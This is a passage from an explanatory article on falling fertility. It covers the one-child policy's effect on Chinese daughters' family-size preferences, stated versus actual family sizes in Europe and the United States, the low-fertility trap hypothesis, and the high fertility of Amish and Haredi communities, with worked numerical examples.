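| Mothers | 10 | 2.3–4.1 | 4.1 | 1 |
| Daughters | 7 | 1.6–2.9 | 2.9 | 1.6 |
| Granddaughters | 6 | 1.4–2.5 | 2.5 | 1.6 |

Without a policy, births fall slowly because each generation is still trying to match the larger families of the one before. A granddaughter who ignored her mother's example would have two children, but she has 2.5. With the policy, the mother's example lowers births instead. The daughters are free to have as many children as they like, but they have only 1.6, and their own daughters follow their example and also have 1.6. Prices, incomes and *g* are the same in both columns, so the whole difference comes from a limit that ended two generations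 earlier.

Guo and colleagues call the mother's example a norm, but a woman who wants one child because she grew up as an only child may not be responding to anyone's expectations. If she would still want one child even if nobody knew or cared how many she had, her taste has changed. The formula is consistent with either a norm or a change in taste.

In a longer version of the model, the example a woman follows is a weighted average of her mother's family size and that of her peers. If only peers mattered, the policy's effects would not pass from one generation to the next, because any family size within the range could persist as long as everyone expected it, whatever had happened to the mothers. When mothers matter too, their experience helps determine which family size everyone expects.

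### What happened to the daughters

To test the model, Guo and colleagues used the fact that provinces began enforcing the one-child rule at different times. Heilongjiang and Jilin began in 1979 and most others by 1982, but a few began after 1984, and Xinjiang began in 1992. The mother of a girl who was five when enforcement began had already had several years to have another baby, while the mother of a girl born a year after it began had not. They compared urban Han women born between 1969 and 1980 by their age when the policy began in their province, controlling for province, birth year and each province's own trend. The data came from the 2020 census, taken almost five years after the government had let every couple have two children.

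| Daughter's age when the policy began | Fewer siblings | Fewer children of her own by 2020 | Fewer children of her own by 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Born that year | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Born the following year | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.04 |

All the numbers are relative to women who were five when the policy began. Dividing 0.22 by 0.33 gives 0.67, so for each child by which the policy reduced a mother's family, her daughter later had about two-thirds of a child fewer. None of the differences up to 2013 is statistically significant. This is roughly what we would expect if the limit had been hiding differences in what the women wanted, because hardly any of them could legally have had a second child until then.

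The direction of this result is easier to believe than its size. The sample ends with women born in 1980, so those born a year after the policy began must come from Heilongjiang and Jilin, the provinces that started in 1979. The main estimate therefore depends on a single year's births in two northeastern provinces. It also seems too large. Guo and colleagues find that nearly all of the effect came from births after the limit ended, when the women were between their mid-thirties and early fifties. Second births among urban women in this age group peaked at 10.2 per 1,000 in 2017. Even five years at that rate would have added only about 0.05 children per woman. The youngest women must have had more than that, but a gap of 0.22 is still hard to explain. The estimate is also imprecise, with a margin of error running from about 0.07 to 0.36.

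In a 1987 survey that asked mothers how many children they would want if there were no limits, those affected by the policy wanted as many as other mothers did. The policy had changed how many children they had without changing how many they wanted. Their daughters answered a similar question between 2014 and 2018, and those whose mothers had been more exposed to the policy wanted fewer children. The grandchildren showed the same pattern, though some were only ten years old, and answers at that age are weak evidence of what they will want as adults.

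Parents usually seem to influence what their children want through both their beliefs and their actions, which researchers struggle to separate. Under the one-child policy, mothers still wanted larger families, but their daughters came to want families closer to the size their mothers had been forced to have.

Simpler explanations do not fit well. Women with fewer siblings might have received more schooling, worked more or lived with parents who could help with a baby, and any of these would have changed how much they gave up by having a child. Guo and colleagues found no clear effect of the policy on the daughters' education, work or living arrangements. The policy did raise the daughters' dowries, which may have given them more say at home. More say would help a woman get the small family she wanted but would not explain why she wanted it. The daughters also married somewhat later, though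 they were no more likely to stay single or childless.

To estimate how much peers contributed, Guo and colleagues looked at urban women from ethnic minorities. The government had mostly exempted their mothers, but they lived among Han women whose mothers had faced the limit. Minority women who had been one year old when the policy began had about 0.07 fewer children than older women, close to the gap of 0.08 among Han women. From this, Guo and colleagues calculate that a mother's own family size accounts for at least a fifth of the effect. The sample included few minority women, so the estimate is rough. But it fits evidence from the 1970s campaign, when exempt minorities also began to have smaller families.

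### Only children and the families they want

In *Only Children and Low Family Size Ideals*, Chen and Gietel-Basten (2025) compared people born just before and just after the start of 1980. Among people with urban household registration, the share of only children had been rising for years, but it jumped from 27 percent for those born right before 1980 to 42 percent for those born right after. If growing up without siblings affects how many children people want, the number they want should also change abruptly at that point.

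A national survey asked people how many children they would want if there were no policy restrictions. The average answer dropped from 1.72 to 1.62 at the cutoff. About 15.5% of people born after the cutoff were only children because of the policy. If they account for the whole drop, their ideal number of children must have fallen by an average of 0.1/0.155, or about 0.64. Other versions of the calculation gave 0.59 and 0.69.

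Chen and Gietel-Basten checked whether something else had changed for people born in 1980. Their mothers were no more educated than those of people born in 1979 and no more likely to belong to the Communist Party. Universities expanded in 1999, about when this group would have been applying, but the drop also appeared among people who had already left school. People with siblings showed no drop. If government propaganda had lowered everyone's ideals directly, theirs should have fallen too.

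The comparison is still imperfect, because a first child born in 1979 could also end up an only child under the policy, since the mother could not have another baby after 1980. Part of the jump at the cutoff must therefore have occurred because fewer second and third children were born after it. The limit changed who was born as well as how they grew up, and families that obeyed it may have differed from those that did not in ways the survey did not measure.

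The estimate for wanting at least two children is harder to accept. It implies being an only child lowered a person's chance of wanting that many by 67 percentage points. Only 72 percent of people born just before the cutoff wanted at least two, so the policy would have had to change the preference of nearly everyone it made an only child. Other versions of the calculation put the effect as low as 19 points. The estimates for the average ideal number of children varied much less, mostly between 0.55 and 0.70, though three of the eleven were no longer statistically significant under a stricter test.

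Evidence from other countries suggests that the effect of siblings depends on the setting. Martin Kolk found that Swedes who gained an extra sibling because their parents had twins had no more children than other Swedes. In Norway, Sara Cools and Rannveig Kaldager Hart found that an extra sibling led men to have more children but women to have fewer, perhaps because daughters saw how hard it was for their mothers to combine work with a large family. Neither study looked at people with no siblings, so the findings do not contradict the Chinese result, but they are a reason not to expect it everywhere.

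Chen and Gietel-Basten think China's only children learned what a family is from the ones they grew up in. Their parents spent heavily on their education and health and expected great success in return. This upbringing could have changed their taste for children, but it could also have taught them that a child needs expensive schooling and the full attention of two parents. A woman who believes that may like children as much as her grandmother did and still conclude that she can afford to raise only one. In Becker's terms, she has learned to demand higher quality, which makes each additional child more expensive.

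Only children also face a practical constraint, because they have no siblings to share the care of aging parents. That care takes time and money that might have gone to a second child of their own. The check on living arrangements by Guo and colleagues accounts for only part of this burden, because a daughter can support her parents without living with them. But parents with one child can also give that child more, so the net effect is uncertain.

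Both studies support one part of the low-fertility trap hypothesis, the claim that small families in one generation lower the family size the next generation wants. But if Gietel-Basten and colleagues are right that China's births would have fallen almost as far without the one-child limit, many of these families would have been small anyway. Their children might then have wanted small families too, only somewhat later.

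### Whether people meant what they said

For decades, the interviewers who asked Chinese couples how many children they wanted often worked for the agencies that punished couples for having too many. Albert Hermalin and Xian Liu compared two surveys of Shanghai from the mid-1980s and found an average ideal of 1.80 children when people answered an interviewer in person and 2.29 when they answered by mail. The gap is large, although the samples also differed in other ways.

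In 1987, a researcher asked women in a Sichuan county how many children they wanted, then had them choose between cards showing different families. Their choices suggested that 80 percent of those who had said "one" wanted more, and that the women on average wanted about half a child more than the 1.73 they had stated.

Chen and Gietel-Basten used the end of the one-child limit to measure how much it had been lowering the number of children people called ideal. By 2014, couples in which either partner was an only child could already have a second child, while other couples had to wait for the reform of October 2015. Chen and Gietel-Basten compared how the two groups' answers changed between surveys in 2014 and 2018. LSE's *China's one-child policy created a generation that prefers smaller families* (2026) reports that relaxing the rules raised the average ideal by about 0.2 children.

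The average among newly eligible couples rose by only 0.03, while the average in the comparison group fell by 0.19. The 2018 survey no longer asked people to set policy aside, and it asked more explicitly how many children they wanted for themselves. These changes may have lowered the answers in both groups. The estimate of 0.2 is therefore correct only if the new wording affected both groups equally. This is a reasonable assumption, but couples with an only child might well have reacted differently to a question about their own wishes.

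Chen and Gietel-Basten interpret the modest rise as a sign that most of the preference for small families in urban China is genuine. If people had only been repeating official policy, the family size they called ideal should have risen much more when the policy changed. But people can remain cautious toward the authorities after a single reform. By 2018 officials were also encouraging second births, so some people may have given a higher number to fit the policy, as others had once given a lower one.

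In comparable national surveys of married women in China, the average ideal family size rose from 1.72 children in 2001 to 1.92 in 2013 and 1.98 in 2017, which coincided with looser rules. A simple trap would not predict this rise. The averages include rural women, leave out unmarried women and do not separate only children from others, so only children could still want fewer. Still, the surveys suggest that the wish for very small families was less fixed than it seemed from the low figures in cities.

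### Births after the limit

The government let couples in which one partner was an only child have a second baby from 2014, and extended this to all couples in January 2016. Births per 1,000 urban women aged 15 to 49 rose from 25.9 in 2015 to 44.2 in 2017, then fell to 28.9 by 2021. If most couples had been waiting for permission to have a second child, births should have stayed higher after the initial jump.

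Most of the short boom came from second births, which rose from 8.9 per 1,000 women in 2015 to 22.1, then fell to 12.1 in 2021. Guo, Yi and Zhang attribute the boom mainly to a backlog of older women having the second child they had wanted for years. But the 2021 rate was still about a third higher than the 2015 rate, so ending the limit seems to have had a lasting effect on some couples, though one far too small to bring fertility back to two children per woman.

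China allowed three children per couple in 2021, but fertility kept falling, from 1.16 births per woman that year to about 1.06 in 2022, when the number of births dropped below 10 million and the population shrank for the first time in six decades. The United Nations put the rate at 1.00 for 2023, and LSE still gave 1.00 as the current estimate in March 2026. This is about the rate Song wanted for the 1980s. The open letter's thirty years ended in 2010, and couples now have one child on average without anyone requiring it.

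In 2025 the government introduced a childcare subsidy and made the last year of preschool free. It is too early to know whether either measure has raised births. Shuang Chen told LSE that if people's preferences have changed fundamentally, the problem is "no longer about financial barriers". She does not expect a dramatic reversal. Guo, Yi and Zhang list high child-rearing costs alongside a low desire for children, norms that leave women with most of the work at home, and the habit of having one child.

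It is hard to decide between these views from the surveys, because respondents were told to ignore the birth limits but not the price of an apartment or a tutor. Someone who answered "one" may have had those costs in mind. The comparisons around 1980 partly avoid this problem, because people born a year apart face almost the same prices. They are good evidence that family background made a difference, but they don't show how much of the low average is due to background and how much to cost.

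The model by Guo and colleagues helps explain why a subsidy might do little even if cost matters. In the example above, the granddaughters have 1.6 children each, and income divided by the cost of a child is 6. Suppose the ratio would stay at 6 for their own daughters without a subsidy. A subsidy that cut the cost of a child by 10 percent would not change the daughters' births, because their mothers' number would still lie inside the range in which women copy. The cut would have to exceed 14 percent to have any effect and reach about 34 percent to raise births to 2.1. If women ignored their mothers' example, a 5 percent cut would be enough to raise births to 2.1.

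Guo and colleagues conclude that governments that want more births need a "big push" to change what people expect of one another, and they suggest public campaigns. In the example, the push could be temporary. If one generation had 2.1 children, the next would copy them even after the subsidy ended, just as earlier generations kept copying the small families that the limit produced.

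## Rich countries since the 1980s: a lasting two-child ideal and fewer births

No government in Western Europe or North America has limited how many children a couple may have, yet Spain's fertility rate in 2023 was 1.12 births per woman, not far above China's. Most people in these countries still tell interviewers that two children is the best number. Some researchers think that high rents, insecure jobs and the lack of a suitable partner keep people from having the children they want. Others think people want children less than they used to, even though many still answer "two".

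### Two children in surveys, fewer in life

The family size that Europeans consider ideal barely changed for three decades. *Two Is Best?* (Sobotka and Beaujouan 2014) compared 168 surveys of women of childbearing age in 37 countries between 1979 and 2012. Six in ten women thought two children ideal, and the share was similar in every part of Europe. Countries where women had once named larger numbers moved toward two, and the average ideal settled near 2.2 in most places. In most countries of the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, more than half of women aged 15 to 64 also name two, and on average only about 8 percent name one. The OECD's question concerns families in general, so the answers mostly measure the social norm.

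Births are well below these ideals. *The Ideal and Reality in European Family Size*, from the Institute for Family Studies, gives figures for four European countries. In the United States, the ideal has been about 2.5 children for more than fifty years (Behrman, Marshall and Keusch, *Is there a strong two-child norm among U.S. women?*), but the fertility rate in 2024 was 1.6 (Hotchkiss and Partey 2026, *Declining Birth Rates in the US*).

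| Country | Ideal number of children | Children per woman | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 2.5 | about 2 | 0.5 |
| Germany | about 2 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| Spain | 2.1 | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| United States | about 2.5 | 1.6 | 0.9 |
| Poland | 2.2 | 1.2 | 1.0 |

The European figures are older than the American ones, and births have fallen since. By 2023 the French rate was 1.66, according to *Value Change and the New Wave of Fertility Postponement in Western Europe* (Lindström, Guetto and Vignoli, 2026). Even the Nordic countries, which demographers had long considered good places to combine work and children, reached record lows in 2023 or 2024: 1.43 in Sweden, 1.40 in Norway and 1.25 in Finland.

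Part of the gap arises because the total fertility rate falls while women are postponing births, even if they eventually have just as many children. Suppose every woman has two children, but the average age of mothers rises by a tenth of a year every year. Each calendar year then has only nine-tenths of the births it would otherwise have had, and the total fertility rate is 1.8. But Kearney and Levine (2025), in *Why Is Fertility So Low in High Income Countries?*, find that women in more recent generations also have fewer children over their whole lives and are more likely to have none.

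### The second demographic transition

In 1986 the demographers Ron Lesthaeghe and Dirk van de Kaa proposed the best-known theory that attributes the decline to changed values. They argued that a second demographic transition had begun. The first had reduced families from five or six children to about two. In the second, people marry later or not at all, live together unmarried, divorce more often and put off having children, and fertility stays below replacement. Lesthaeghe and van de Kaa attributed these changes to rising individual autonomy.

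The theory assumes that people pay most attention to needs they could not take for granted as children. Europeans who grew up in the prosperity after the Second World War had little reason to worry about food or safety, so they cared more about self-expression and the quality of their relationships, and less about religion and convention. The highly educated changed first and others followed. If the theory is right, this is a clear case of endogenous value change, because parents who valued security gave their children secure childhoods, and those children grew up to value other things.

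Critics object that the theory describes these changes better than it explains them. If researchers infer that people value autonomy because they cohabit and delay children, they cannot also use autonomy to explain those choices. They need a separate measure of values, but the usual questionnaires on "postmaterialist" priorities have proved hard to validate. The theory also accounts for marriage and divorce better than for births, as Lesthaeghe has acknowledged. It failed to predict the return to higher fertility in some rich countries, according to the Catalan journal Revista IDEES. Other scholars then argued that births recover once men do their share at home, but that theory did not predict the sharp fall in Nordic births after 2010.

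Nakakuni and colleagues also find that, among high-income countries, fertility tends to be lower where more people call having children a duty to society and where more people think men have a stronger right than women to scarce jobs. If autonomy alone reduced births, the more traditional countries should have more of them. These comparisons don't show what causes what, and many of the links disappear once the researchers adjust for income and other norms.

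Lindström and colleagues tested whether values changed when births did, using interviews from 2002 to 2022 with 33,642 native-born women aged 20 to 39 in 17 Western European countries. Each woman rated how much she resembled people with various aims in life. The researchers used her answers to calculate one score for "openness to change", which covers pleasure, novelty and making one's own decisions, and another for "conservation", which covers security, tradition and conformity.

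The share of women who had not yet had a child rose from about 74 to 83 percent among those in their twenties, and from about 24 to 34 percent among those in their thirties. Average values hardly changed, but values did matter for individual women. Among those in their thirties, 39 percent of the most open had no child, compared with 18 percent of the least open.

Among women in their thirties, each additional point of openness raised the predicted chance of having no child by about 11 percentage points. By a rough calculation, average openness would have had to rise by almost 0.9 points, more than one and a half standard deviations, to produce the whole ten-percentage-point rise in childlessness. In Southern Europe, the only region where values clearly shifted, openness rose by 0.22 points, enough to raise childlessness by about two percentage points. When women were compared by education,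 childlessness clearly rose only among the least educated in their thirties, who held the most traditional values.

Motherhood may make women more conservative, which would exaggerate the link between values and children. But in the two survey rounds that covered women's plans to have children, those plans showed the same link to values. The study is good evidence against the idea that a general turn toward autonomy caused the recent decline. It is weaker evidence about the 1970s and 1980s, when the theory's supporters think most of the change happened.

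### How a low-fertility trap would work

In *The Low Fertility Trap Hypothesis*, Lutz, Skirbekk and Testa (2006) asked why official forecasters assumed that life expectancy would keep rising but that fertility would stop falling. At the time, the United Nations expected fertility in every country below 1.3 children per woman to recover to 1.85. Lutz and colleagues found no theory that justified this, and proposed three ways in which low fertility might instead lead to further declines.

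The simplest reason births keep falling is that women who have few children have few daughters, so the number of births declines even if each daughter has as many children as her mother did. China's planners faced the same arithmetic.

A second mechanism works through family-size ideals, which young people learn from their parents, friends, neighbors and the media. If they see few children, they come to think of a small family as part of a good life. They then have fewer children themselves, and the next generation sees fewer still. Lutz and colleagues expected ideals to fall long after births did, because in poorer countries ideals took decades to fall after child deaths did.

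The remaining mechanism builds on the economist Richard Easterlin's argument that couples compare the income they expect with the standard of living they grew up with. Children from small families share their parents' wealth with fewer siblings, so they get used to more comfort. When they grow up, an aging population means higher pension costs, and governments tend to make the young bear the cuts. This widens the gap between what they hope for and what they can afford, so they have fewer children or have them later. Their taste for other things may have changed while their taste for children stayed the same.

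A simple formula, which does not come from Lutz and colleagues, shows how the first two mechanisms combine. Let *I* be one generation's ideal and *F* the number of children it has. If the young adjust part of the way toward what they see, their own ideal is

*I* − *k*(*I* − *F*),

where *k* is the share of the gap that they close. Suppose that *k* is one half, that obstacles such as housing costs always keep people 0.6 children below their ideal, and that 49 percent of babies are girls who grow up.

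| Generation | Ideal | Children per woman | Women | Births |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2.2 | 1.6 | 1,000 | 1,600 |
| Second | 1.9 | 1.3 | 780 | 1,020 |
| Third | 1.6 | 1.0 | 500 | 500 |

Births fall by more than two-thirds in two generations, although the obstacles never get worse. If a government removed all the obstacles for the second generation, women would have as many children as they wanted, 1.9 each. Ideals would then stay at 1.9 instead of returning to 2.2, so the population would still shrink.

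Lutz and colleagues thought the possibility of a low-fertility trap gave governments a reason to act early, while young people still wanted two children. They did not claim that Europe was already in one.

### Whether ideals followed births down

In 2003, Joshua Goldstein, Wolfgang Lutz and Maria Rita Testa reported what looked like the first sign of the trap. Young women in the German-speaking countries gave an average ideal family size of only 1.7 children in a 2001 survey. Births had fallen earlier in Germany and Austria than elsewhere in Europe, and these women belonged to the first generation to grow up among the small families of the 1970s.

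Testa and Leonardo Grilli then compared regions across the 15 countries then in the European Union. In regions where people aged 40 to 60 had had fewer children, people aged 20 to 39 were more likely to want a small family. The link was stronger where the older group averaged under 1.5 children. The trap predicts this pattern, but Testa and Grilli had data from a single year, and expensive housing or poor childcare in a region could explain small families and low ideals in both generations.

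Studying migrants avoids that problem. Nakakuni and colleagues cite a study by Holger Stichnoth and Mustafa Yeter, who compared immigrants to Germany from the same country of origin at times when its fertility differed. For each additional child per woman in the home country, the immigrants had about 0.15 more children. If *k* in the formula were also 0.15, ideals would fall by 0.09 per generation instead of 0.3. The influence may be stronger on people who never leave, but the result is some reason to think that any trap develops slowly.

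The average ideal of 1.7 children among young women in Germany and Austria in 2001 was not the start of a general decline. These women were still of childbearing age in 2012, so if they had kept their low ideals and younger women had shared them, the averages for both countries should have fallen well below two. Sobotka and Beaujouan found no survey that suggested a decline below 1.9. The 2001 result may have been an unusually low reading, or the women may have raised their ideals as they got older.

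Southern Europe is a harder test, because births there had been very low for a long time. Even so, ideals in Italy stayed stable, according to N-IUSSP's *The decline of family size ideals and the Great Recession in Europe*. In Greece, ideals fell while actual family size did not change, which narrowed the gap between them by 0.2 to 0.4 children. The timing suggests that Greeks lowered their ideals in response to an economic crisis. If so, their answers to a question meant to measure what people want reflected a change in their circumstances.

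In the OECD figures, though, about 15 percent of women in Italy, Portugal, Austria, the Czech Republic and Slovakia call one child ideal, roughly twice the usual share. Low fertility may therefore make the one-child family more acceptable without ending the two-child norm. The evidence that small families lower the next generation's ideals is stronger for urban China, where families were small because of a law.

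### The fall in ideals after 2012

More recent surveys do show a decline. *Falling Fertility* (Fernández, Berniell and Onofri, 2026) reports that the average ideal in high-income countries fell from 2.42 to 2.31 children between 2012 and 2022. Over a similar period, the share of people who intended to have a child within three years fell from 28 to 21 percent. The ideal fell by less than 5 percent, while the share intending to have a child fell by a quarter, which suggests that many people put off or gave up on having a child without much changing the number they considered ideal. The average ideal is also still above replacement level, so ideals have not fallen as far as the trap hypothesis suggested they might.

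Fernández and colleagues used two international surveys that asked about family plans and attitudes, each carried out twice, about ten years apart. They attributed a share of each decline to each attitude that had changed. Such a decomposition usually multiplies the change in how common an attitude is by the difference in plans between people who hold it and people who do not.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 35 percent of people who think children are necessary for a fulfilled life intend to have a child soon, compared with 15 percent of everyone else. If the share who think so falls from 65 to 30 percent, the overall share who intend to have a child soon falls from 28 to 21 percent. In the decomposition, this one attitude would account for the whole seven-point drop, because the 35-point fall in the share who hold it is multiplied by the 20-point gap in intentions between the two groups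 (0.35 × 20 = 7).

Three attitudes stood out in the real data:

- Fewer people believed that women or men need children to lead a fulfilled life. This attitude changed the most and contributed most to the fall in intentions, above all among less educated women.
- More people thought that children interfere with their parents' freedom.
- More people approved of mothers of young children having jobs, which accounted for a larger part of the decline among people with university-level education.

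Changes in who does the housework and growing conflict between work and family contributed little.

These results do not prove that the attitudes caused the decline. In the invented example, people might have stopped believing that they needed children and then dropped their plans. Or they might have dropped their plans first, because they had no partner or could not afford a larger apartment, and then told the interviewer that a person can be perfectly happy without children. The arithmetic would be the same in both cases, and also if a third factor, such as less time spent with other people, had weakened both the belief and the plans. The method also assumes that someone who loses the belief starts to plan like those who never had it.

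Fernández and colleagues measured something different from Lindström and colleagues, who found that women's values had hardly changed, so the two findings need not conflict. A woman may value her freedom exactly as much as her mother did and still be more likely to say that children interfere with it, because parents now spend more time on each child or because she would have more to give up. Her answer would then describe a constraint, whereas the belief that people need children to be fulfilled is closer to a value. But the question about fulfilment is about women and men in general, so it may mostly measure what people think is acceptable to say.

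The same ambiguity affects Kearney and Levine's claim that "shifting priorities" explain low fertility better than rising costs do. They argue that parenthood has become less central to adult life as norms changed and people gained more ways to spend their time and money. But new options alone, such as cheaper travel and more interesting careers, can lead someone to have fewer children even if her tastes stay fixed.

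Kearney, Wilson and Barson (2026), in *Marriage, Children, and Life Priorities*, came closer to measuring taste. As part of a survey of nearly 8,000 American adults, they described imaginary lives, randomly varying features such as income, career, home ownership, relationship and children, and asked how satisfying each life would be. Because the descriptions included income and career, people did not have to guess whether they could afford the child.

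Childless people aged 25 to 34 who had never married thought that a good relationship, a good career, ample money and owning a home would each add far more to a life than children would. They thought that having children without a good relationship would make life worse. Parents who were or had been married thought that children made life better. They may have had children because they already felt that way, or come to feel that way afterward, and one survey is not enough to tell which. The younger group also leaves out many people who were eager for a family, because such people have often started one by 34.

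In the United States, too, any loss of desire for children seems to be recent. Hotchkiss and Partey compared generations of women at the same ages and found a sharp drop in the desire for children only in Generation Z, whose oldest members were born in the late 1990s. American fertility had been falling for years before these women reached the usual age for having children, so their weaker desire cannot explain the earlier decline.

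### People who say something stops them

The United Nations Population Fund (UNFPA), by contrast, argued in its 2025 report on world population, which drew on an international survey, that the real crisis was people's inability to have the number of children they wanted. On this view, the number of children people want has changed much less than the conditions for having them.

Perfil's *Por qué los argentinos postergan tener hijos* (2026) describes a later survey by UNFPA and the polling firm Voices! in Argentina, where fertility has dropped to 1.2 children per woman. Of people aged 18 to 45, 57 percent had fewer children than they wanted. They named the economy, jobs, housing and the difficulty of combining work with children as the main obstacles.

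The 57 percent includes people who have not finished having children or have not started, so it is less alarming than it sounds. Suppose everyone in a country wants two children and has them, without difficulty, at 30 and 33. If there are equal numbers of people at each age from 18 to 45, 54 percent of respondents will not yet have the number they want, because those aged 18 to 32 make up 15 of the 28 ages. A better measure would compare the answers of people near the end of their childbearing years with what they had hoped for when they were young.

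There is better evidence that some obstacles are real. Hotchkiss and Partey found that women in every generation since the baby boomers have had more medical difficulty having children than earlier women did at the same age. Goldin (2025), in *The Downside of Fertility*, attributes the decline from the 1970s to the early 2000s to greater female autonomy and a mismatch between men and women: a woman with a career gains from an equal marriage, while a man often gains from a traditional one. A woman who doubts that a husband will do his share may wait too long or decide against children. She may want two children throughout and lack only a partner she would be willing to have them with. This explanation would also fit the lower fertility of the more traditional rich countries. Fernández and colleagues found that housework mattered little, but they were explaining changes in preferences in a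 later period, so both findings can be right.

A gap between ideal and actual family size is still weak evidence that something prevented the missing births. Lutz and colleagues note that people's wishes compete with one another, so some demographers treat the stated ideal as an upper limit. Clinics could supply contraceptives to women in poor countries who had more children than they wanted, but it is much less clear what would help a couple who want two children, two careers and plenty of free time. In an experiment with young American women, Behrman and colleagues found that the preference for two children was not strong once the competing demands of work, money and family were considered.

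Many people may not have a settled wish. Gauthier, Mynarska and Alkoç (2026), in *The ambivalent childbearing motivations among young adults*, report that many people see benefits in having children but that their worries often outweigh them. For these people, the two explanations are hard to separate. A couple who badly want a second child will often have one even in a small apartment, while a couple who want one only mildly will not. Both could truthfully call housing an obstacle. The birth rate could fall because housing became scarcer or because more couples came to want a second child only mildly.

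Asking people to list their obstacles cannot distinguish these cases. A better test would remove an obstacle for some people and not for others. If winners of a lottery for affordable apartments went on to have close to two children while the losers stayed well below that, it would be hard to argue that people no longer wanted two. Existing policies are a cruder test. Nakakuni and colleagues judge that measures to encourage births seem to work, but only modestly. A weak desire for children would explain this, but so would payments that cover only a small part of what a child costs.

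Interviews that follow the same people from about age 20 would also help. If attitudes drive the decline, people should stop thinking of children as necessary before they give up their plans to have them. If obstacles drive it, a breakup or job loss should come first, then the abandoned plan, and then the change in attitude. Repeating the experiment with imaginary lives every ten years could also show whether later generations rate children lower at the same age when the descriptions of money, work and relationships stay the same. Kearney and colleagues have provided a starting point for the United States, but no earlier generation took part in such an experiment.

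## Communities that kept large families, and whether the change will reverse itself

In some communities in rich countries, families still raise five to seven children. The best known are the Old Order Amish of North America and the ultra-Orthodox Jews (Haredim) of Israel. Both have access to modern medicine and live among people who have about two children. If their children also want large families, these communities will grow while others shrink. Average family size could then rise again even if no one who now wants two children changes her mind.

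### The Amish and the Haredim

The Amish are a Protestant group who travel by horse and buggy and restrict their use of modern technology. Elizabethtown College's *Amish Population Profile 2026* (2026) puts their number at 421,200, up 32 percent since 2017. Families have five or more children on average, at least 85 percent of the children join the church as young adults, and few outsiders join. The college estimates that the population doubles about every 20 years, but its figures since 2017 imply about 22 years, and growth in the latest year was slower still.

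Israeli researchers disagree about the number of Haredim. *State of Haredi Society Annual Report 2025* (Regev and Miletzky, 2026) gives lower figures than *Annual Statistical Report on Ultra-Orthodox (Haredi) Society in Israel 2025* (Cahaner and Malach, 2025). Regev and Miletzky identified Haredim in government records with an algorithm that uses clues such as where people live.

| | Regev and Miletzky | Cahaner and Malach |
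|---|---|---|
| Haredim in 2025 | 1.31 million | 1.45 million |
| Share of Israel's population | 12.9% | 14.3% |
| Growth per year | 3.45% | about 4.2% |
| Children per Haredi woman | 6.2 (2023) | 6.5 (2021–23) |
| Children per woman, other Jews | 2.3 | 2.2 |

Regev and Miletzky estimate that 13.5 percent of young Haredim leave the community and that 1.5 percent of other young Jews join it. They project that Haredim will make up 18 to 23 percent of Israel's population in 2065, depending on how far their fertility falls, compared with 32 percent in the official forecast.

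By Regev and Miletzky's figures, the Haredi fertility rate rose for almost fifty years, from 4.8 in 1955 to 7.3 in 2003, so the Haredim did not simply hold on to an old custom. Among the Litvaks, the stream that puts the most weight on religious study, the rate doubled from 3.7 to 7.4. The early figures are probably less reliable, because the algorithm behind them depends partly on a map of schools that operated in the past decade. But the rise is large, and it happened while Israel was getting richer and healthier. Over much the same period, the fertility rate of Israel's Arab citizens fell from 6.2 in 1973 to 2.6.

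### What keeps families large

Haredim regard the biblical command to "be fruitful and multiply" as binding, and their communities expect people to marry young. Only 9 percent of Haredim aged 25 to 29 are single, compared with 64 percent of other Israeli Jews. Regev and Miletzky link the long rise in fertility to the "society of learners", a model that took hold in the late 1970s. Under this model, men devote themselves to religious study and large families carry great prestige.

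The community also lowers the cost of raising children. Parents help newlyweds buy an apartment, and charitable funds offer interest-free loans. According to Cahaner and Malach, Haredi households spend 3,653 shekels per person a month, while other Jewish households spend 6,284. Among Haredi boys, 16 percent take any of the national school-leaving exams, compared with 86 percent of pupils in the state systems. Haredi parents face less pressure to spend on what Becker called child "quality," which makes each additional child expensive elsewhere.

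Amish families avoid some of the same costs. Amish children usually leave school at about 14, and families move to new settlements to find affordable farmland and rural isolation. A typical congregation has only 20 to 40 households, so a couple who stopped at two children would stand out.

Haredi families have stayed large even though about 81 percent of Haredi women have jobs, nearly the same share as among other Jewish women, though often with short hours and low pay. Ynetnews' *Israel's high birth rate masks deep socioeconomic challenges, experts warn* reports that Haredi fertility fell less than expected after the government cut child allowances in the early 2000s, even as Haredi women's employment rose from 47 to 81 percent. If allowances had been the main reason for having six or seven children, the cuts should have reduced fertility more.

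Haredi fertility has still dropped by about one child per woman since 2003. It fell much more in some places, such as the city of Elad, where the rate went from 8.5 in 2002 to 5.2 in 2023. Regev and Miletzky think the ideal of a large family is intact and that couples are adapting to expensive housing and more demanding jobs for women. That is plausible, but they did not ask women how many children they want. They infer it from births and marriages, which would look much the same if the ideal were slowly weakening.

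### How a large-family group gains share

Suppose 100 of every 1,000 women belong to a group whose members have six children each, and the other 900 have two each. Half of all children are girls, and all of them grow up. Some daughters of the large-family group leave it and have two children each, and nobody joins. The group's share of the next generation depends on how many daughters leave.

| Share of daughters who leave | Women in the large-family group | Other women | Large-family share |
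|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 240 | 960 | 20% |
| 60% | 120 | 1,080 | 10% |
| 80% | 60 | 1,140 | 5% |

The group stops gaining share when 60 percent leave. More generally, if *x* is its share of all women, *L* its number of children per woman and *S* everyone else's, it gains share as long as the leaving rate is below

(1 − *x*)(1 − *S*/*L*).

This limit falls as the group grows, because a larger group sends more leavers into the rest of the population. If 20 percent leave each generation, the group's share rises from 10 percent to 20, 34 and 49 percent over three generations, and eventually levels off at 70 percent. The group never becomes the whole population, because its leavers keep joining the small-family population.

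Haredim make up 16 percent of Israel's Jews and have 6.2 children per woman, compared with 2.3 among other Jews. Ignoring people who join, about 53 percent of Haredi children would have to leave the community before its share of the Jewish population stopped growing, but only 13.5 percent do. At that rate, Haredi fertility could fall below three children per woman and the community's share would still grow for now.

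Gaining share does not guarantee that a population grows. Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues (2022), in *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth*, point out that if nobody joins, a large-family group shrinks whenever

*p* × *F* < 1,

where *F* is the number of daughters each woman has and *p* the share of them who stay. They also give an example with movement in both directions. Women in the large-family group have 1.2 daughters each and keep 80 percent of them. Other women have 0.33 daughters each and lose a quarter of them to the large-family group. Daughters strongly resemble their mothers in this society, yet its population still declines. The Haredim are nowhere near this point, since each woman has about three daughters and roughly 2.6 of them stay. The condition matters more for ordinary religious families in rich countries, who may have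 only slightly more than two children.

### Mothers and daughters in 40 developing countries

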